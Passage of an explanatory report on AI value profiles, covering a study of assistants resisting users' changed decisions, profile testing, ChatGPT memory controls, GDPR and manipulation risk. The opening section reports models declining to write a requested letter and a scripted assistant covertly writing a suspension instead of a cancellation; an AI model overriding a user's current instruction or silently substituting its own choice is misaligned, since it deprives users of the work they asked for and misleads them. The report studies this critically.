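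An assistant can also directly resist a user's change of mind. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had language models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive, who then asked for a letter that went against the earlier conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in only 4 of 45 cases, while GPT-5.5 always did. Without the earlier conversation, all five models tested this way, including Claude and GPT-5.5, wrote every letter. Newer models may behave differently.

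Yang then tested the effect on 360 people, using an assistant with scripted replies. In an invented scenario, participants had supported a startup, decided to withdraw their investment and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant complied, 88% sent the cancellation. For a second group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out. In that group, 75% sent the suspension and 12% sent a cancellation. They were no more likely than the first group to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

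Of the 45 people who sent the suspension, most said afterwards that they preferred it, but 11 still said that they wanted to cancel. Of the people whose assistant had complied, 43% also said that they preferred the suspension.

Yang concludes that an assistant can draw on a person's history when helping them, but should follow their current instruction. Checking first also has a drawback, since only 61% of participants sent the letter when the assistant asked, before writing it, whether they wanted to hear its opinion. Yang therefore recommends reserving such questions for decisions with high enough stakes.

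This rule is harder to apply to a support agent, because people often use one to help them keep to a goal when they are tempted to give up. Whether the agent holds them to the goal should depend on whether they have agreed to it. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked it to do so, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. A support agent can likewise ask in advance which goals the user wants to be held to, and for how long, and follow the user's current instructions on everything else.

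## How can a learned value profile be tested and corrected?

An assistant can follow a user's current instructions and still give poor advice if it is wrong about what matters to them. Developers can't observe a person's true value weights, so they have to judge a profile indirectly. They can compare it with the user's questionnaire answers, use it to predict choices that the system didn't learn from, ask the user whether it is right, or check whether it leads to better advice and decisions. Any of these tests can pass a wrong profile or fail an accurate one.

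| Test | How a wrong profile can pass | How an accurate profile can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with self-report | The user idealises themselves in the questionnaire and in the material the system learned from | The questionnaire scores are noisy |
| Prediction of new choices | Habits, prices or common tastes explain the choices | The user often acts against their own values, or the system has the wrong impacts |
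| The user's endorsement | The description is flattering or vague | It names a value that the user doesn't like to admit |
| Better advice or decisions | The adviser would have helped just as much without a profile | The system has the wrong impacts, or bad luck spoils a good decision |

Measurement error in a questionnaire limits how closely learned value profiles can agree with its scores. If the scores have a reliability of 0.70, even profiles that matched everyone's real weights exactly would correlate with the scores at only √0.70, or about 0.84.

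The tests can also be too easy, because people have so much in common that even the average profile would often pass. A developer should therefore count only how much better the learned profile does than the average one.

The prediction test should use new choices from a different part of the user's life, because wrong weights can reproduce familiar choices exactly, as they did for the simulated drivers.

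The most relevant test for a support agent is whether the profile improves its advice, but this is also the hardest test to run. A developer could randomly give the same adviser the user's own profile, the average profile or no profile, and ask users some weeks later how satisfied they are with their decisions. If using their own profile made no difference, the developer would still have to find out whether the weights or the impacts were wrong.

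### Does the advice reflect the profile?

A value profile can improve advice only if it changes the advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested whether it does in November 2026, using their system, which chooses two target values for each question by multiplying PVQ scores by relevance ratings.

The profiles came from a nationally representative sample of 959 Americans who had filled in the PVQ. The researchers selected 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible, eight for each of the nineteen values. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each involving a conflict between values from different parts of Schwartz's circle. The researchers used most of them to develop their methods and kept 132 for the final test. For each personalised version of the system, the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 20,064 pieces of advice, one for each combination of profile and test dilemma.

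Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values. The match in the table is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A third model, GPT-4o, rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| What the adviser had | Match with the profile | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
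| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All nineteen values | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The two target values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Target values, plus an adjustment to the model's internal activity | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Target values, plus extra training for each value | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic data barely helped, and two well-chosen values worked better than all nineteen. The researchers could test only the first four versions on a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and those ranked in the same order.

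In a smaller test, Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the part of the targeted prompt that names relevant values the user considers unimportant. The match fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. Much of the targeted prompt's benefit may therefore come from telling the adviser which relevant values matter less to the user.

A relevance score shows whether a value bears on a decision, not whether a particular option would help or harm that value. In one of the dilemmas, a festival organiser has to decide whether a sports brand may stage a night show on a bay where seagrass is recovering and seabirds roost. Concern for nature is relevant, so it should get a 1 whether the organiser approves the show or cancels it. An impact model would give the show a negative number for nature. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system leaves the judgement about impact to the model that writes the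 advice.

The harm is explicit in this dilemma. Where the harm is less obvious, the adviser could talk about protecting nature but recommend the more damaging option. It might still get a high rating, because the rating measures the values an answer expresses, not the consequences of following it.

The people described by the 152 profiles never saw the advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh preferred an automatic rating because users' opinions would also depend on other qualities of the answer. As a check, they asked 51 other people to rate the values in some of the answers. These readers rated the target values only 0.19 points stronger, on a six-point scale, in the targeted answers than in the unpersonalised ones. The check used the version that changes only the prompt, which has the weakest effect of the three. The readers' ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.48, so the automatic measure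 reflects something people can see. But the readers were told to ignore how important each value was to them, so the study can't show whether anyone found the advice more useful.

The match was lowest for users who cared most about power and achievement. The researchers suspect that language models lean towards caution and concern for others by default. If so, the users whose priorities differ most from these defaults have the most to gain from personalisation, but get advice that suits them less well than it suits other users.

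### Showing users what a model has inferred

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, present a method for turning a preference model's inferences into sentences that a user can correct, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". It works as follows:

1. A language model looks at pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each one.
2. It condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions. For moral dilemmas, the ten dimensions included moral integrity, privacy, financial prudence and decisiveness, so some are personal values and others are closer to style.
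3. It compares options on each dimension, which gives every option a score.
4. The system links these scores to the numbers that represent each option inside the preference model. It can then express what it learns from a choice in terms of the named dimensions.

The researchers tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. About a third of the participants only made the choices. After each choice, another third saw three statements about what that choice suggested, and could affirm or remove each one. The rest could change each statement on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

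An affirmed statement counts at the strength the model proposed, and a removed one counts as zero. The system averages these numbers for each dimension and combines the result with what it learned from the choices. Suppose privacy comes up four times, with proposed strengths of +1.5, +1, −1 and +1.5. If the user removes the −1 and affirms the rest, the average rises from 0.75 to 1. Removing a statement can only cancel an inference, so a user who believes the opposite needs the five-step scale.

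| Comparison | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films | Preference for the edited profile, dilemmas | Preference for the edited profile, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against random ones, no editing | +8.1 points | +6.8 points | – | – |
| Affirm or remove, against no editing | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Five-step scale, against no editing | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

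Accuracy here means correctly predicting a choice that the system left out when it fitted the model. To measure preferences, participants compared two summaries of their own tastes or priorities on a six-point scale. Positive numbers indicate a preference for the edited summary.

In the films experiment, profiles in which participants had affirmed or removed statements predicted their choices no better than the unedited versions did, yet participants clearly preferred the edited profiles as descriptions of themselves. The table understates this contrast because the researchers calculated the accuracy figures with settings they selected afterwards, while participants judged profiles that used the original settings. With the original settings, neither kind of editing significantly improved predictions about films.

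Participants may have liked the edited profile because it repeated statements they had just approved, or their edits may describe real tastes that 20 choices among 100 films rarely tested. A researcher could find out which is true by recommending one film based on each profile and asking people afterwards which they enjoyed more.

Editing improved predictions most after the first few choices, when the system had little other information. An assistant with a new user is in the same position, so it should show its early guesses instead of waiting until the profile looks finished.

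### What does a correctable profile need?

A user who reads "You value privacy" can agree or disagree, but can't see where the statement came from. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns about people from what they do on their computers. Each entry it stores contains a statement, a confidence rating, the observations and reasoning behind the statement, and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, for example, the system records as certain that the user is invited, but assigns a confidence of only 0.4 to the statement that they need to buy or rent a suit. Users can edit, delete and add entries.

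Eighteen people judged statements that the system had derived from their email, rating them 76% accurate overall and 100% accurate where the system's confidence was highest. Users could save time by checking the low-confidence entries first. But confidence ratings for values would be harder to verify than those for facts such as whether someone needs a suit, because people may not know whether security matters more to them than freedom.

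Leila's answers about achievement and family changed between January and June. An entry in her profile might give 70% confidence that closeness to her family matters more to her than achievement. It could link to the message where she turned down a promotion to be home by six. It should also include evidence against this conclusion, such as the weekends she spent at the office in May.

Leila also needs a way to reject the entry, but a delete button alone doesn't show why she rejected it. The entry may be wrong, in which case the system should remember the rejection so that it doesn't draw the same conclusion from the same message again. It may be out of date. It may be right but private, in which case the system should stop using it. Or Leila may agree that she holds the value but dispute the evidence, because she actually turned down the promotion to avoid a long commute. Asking her one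 short question about her reason would separate these cases.

Recommender systems already use plain-language profiles. In the approach that *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines, a user can delete a wrongly inferred dislike or add an interest in horror films. But a correction only helps if the rest of the system uses it. *CLEAR* (2026) follows an edit through the later stages of a recommender, which find suitable items, rank them and place them on the screen. Its randomised tests indicate that all three stages affect whether users get more of what they asked for. A developer of a support agent can run a similar check by changing one value in a profile and seeing whether the advice changes where it should.

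### Can an explanation make users accept a wrong profile?

Showing users the evidence and reasoning behind a profile helps them find mistakes, but it also makes the profile more convincing. For example, one participant in Yun and colleagues' study gave up his own answer about national security after reading the model's explanation.

A developer can measure this risk by adding some deliberately false entries, with explanations that are just as fluent, and telling users about them afterwards. Suppose that 70% of a profile's entries are right and that users accept 90% of those. If they also accept 60% of the wrong ones, an accepted entry is right 78% of the time, so their approval has added little. If they accept only 20% of the wrong ones, the figure is 91%. (These numbers are invented.)

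The system can make a user's approval more informative by asking for their view before showing its explanation. It can also link to the original messages, because a summary may leave out context that would make the user object. Users should be able to correct an entry without having to persuade the system. If it answers every rejection with more reasons, entries may remain only because users got tired of disputing them.

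### What can ChatGPT users see and change?

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now store information about their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request to remember or change something, although the researchers identified requests by searching for particular words and may have missed some that were phrased differently.

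About half of the ChatGPT memories (52%) contained psychological information. One described a fear of failure in major career decisions, which an assistant could easily take as evidence that the user values security above achievement. Most memories (84%) came directly from what users had told ChatGPT, so they were faithful to the conversation, but a user's remark can still be a poor guide to their values.

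In June 2026, OpenAI added controls to a page that summarises what ChatGPT remembers. According to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), users can edit the summary, delete single memories, or delete the memory and turn it off without deleting their chats. OpenAI also lets users see sources that contributed to a personalised answer, such as an old chat or a connected email. Depending on the source, they can correct it, delete it, mark it as irrelevant or ask ChatGPT not to mention the subject again.

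These controls cover much of what a correctable profile needs, but OpenAI warns that the listed sources may not include every factor behind an answer. The summary can also be incomplete, according to AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), so a user who finds no errors in it can't conclude that ChatGPT has stored none. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* explains that turning off saved memory doesn't delete what ChatGPT already remembers, and that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it.

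A background process also selects and updates information from users' chats. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user objects that an automatic summary gives people less control than a list of separate memories, and asks for a way to pin exact wording and see earlier versions. Both features would be valuable for a value profile, because without them a later update could undo a correction without the user noticing.

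Even a correct memory doesn't guarantee a suitable answer. OpenAI's figures for how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

### Does EU law specially protect inferred values?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a value profile as personal data if it belongs to an identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits processing data that concern health or reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exemption applies, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* explains. One exemption is the person's explicit consent.

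Personal values are not among the GDPR's special categories of data, but they can reveal information that is. In a case about an anti-corruption law, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether officials could publish the name of someone's partner online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that the court applied Article 9 because the name could reveal the person's sexual orientation. The same reasoning covers other data that indirectly reveal sensitive information. The law firm Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data* adds that it is unclear how far this reasoning extends, and that even a donation to a charity might reveal someone's beliefs.

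Only some parts of a value profile are likely to have special protection. A high weight for stimulation probably reveals no specially protected information. A high weight for tradition might reveal religious beliefs, because tradition is the Schwartz value that correlates most strongly with religiosity. An entry explaining that a user cares about health because of her diabetes contains health data outright.

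Whether Article 9 applies also depends on what the company does with the data. According to Bird & Bird's *Examples and analysis*, a social media provider doesn't come under Article 9 merely because it holds data from which it could infer sensitive facts, provided that it makes no such inferences and takes steps to prevent them. This gives less protection to a company that analyses chats for values than to one that only stores them, because a conclusion about someone's deepest priorities can come close to a philosophical belief.

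An inference being wrong may not be a defence either. Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* describes the question before the court as covering incorrect inferences.

Assistants already store such data. Dash and colleagues found information from the specially protected categories in 7% of memories, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory, most often about health. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the memories, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks.

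The GDPR may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for amending it. That position would keep the current definition of personal data.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a system should have the user's informed and revocable consent whether it gets the profile from a questionnaire or infers it from behaviour. Inferring it from behaviour is the harder case, because someone who fills in a questionnaire at least knows it is about them. A user who agrees to chat with an assistant hasn't agreed to a psychological profile, so the assistant should ask separately. If the user withdraws consent, the company should delete the profile and stop the system from rebuilding it from old chats.

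### How could someone use a profile to manipulate a user?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect advice that fits a person's values to be more persuasive. A company could therefore use a value profile to sell users something they don't need. For example, it could present the same expensive insurance policy as protection for the family to someone who values security, and as a mark of success to someone who values achievement. The researchers see no way to remove this risk from the method itself, and recommend safeguards such as telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values.

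The experiment's prompt told the adviser to adapt its framing, examples and practical advice to the user's values without naming those values in the answer. This made sense in an experiment, where naming the values might have influenced the ratings. In a product, users would not know why they got one recommendation and not another, so developers need to decide deliberately whether to disclose the values behind it.

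An auditor could look for manipulation by asking the same question with several different profiles. If the recommendation changes with the profile, the system is probably using the values to decide what to suggest. If only the arguments change, it may be using the values to persuade users of a conclusion it had already reached. This can be legitimate, as when a support agent reminds every user to take their prescribed medicine and gives each of them the reason they care about most. It is more suspicious when the company earns money from the recommendation.

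Limiting access to the profile also helps. Shaikh and colleagues keep their user model private to the user, and other applications need permission to change its entries. For a value profile, restricting reading as well would be safer. For example, a travel app could send two holiday options to Leila's assistant and get back only the one that suits her better, not how she ranks her family and her career.
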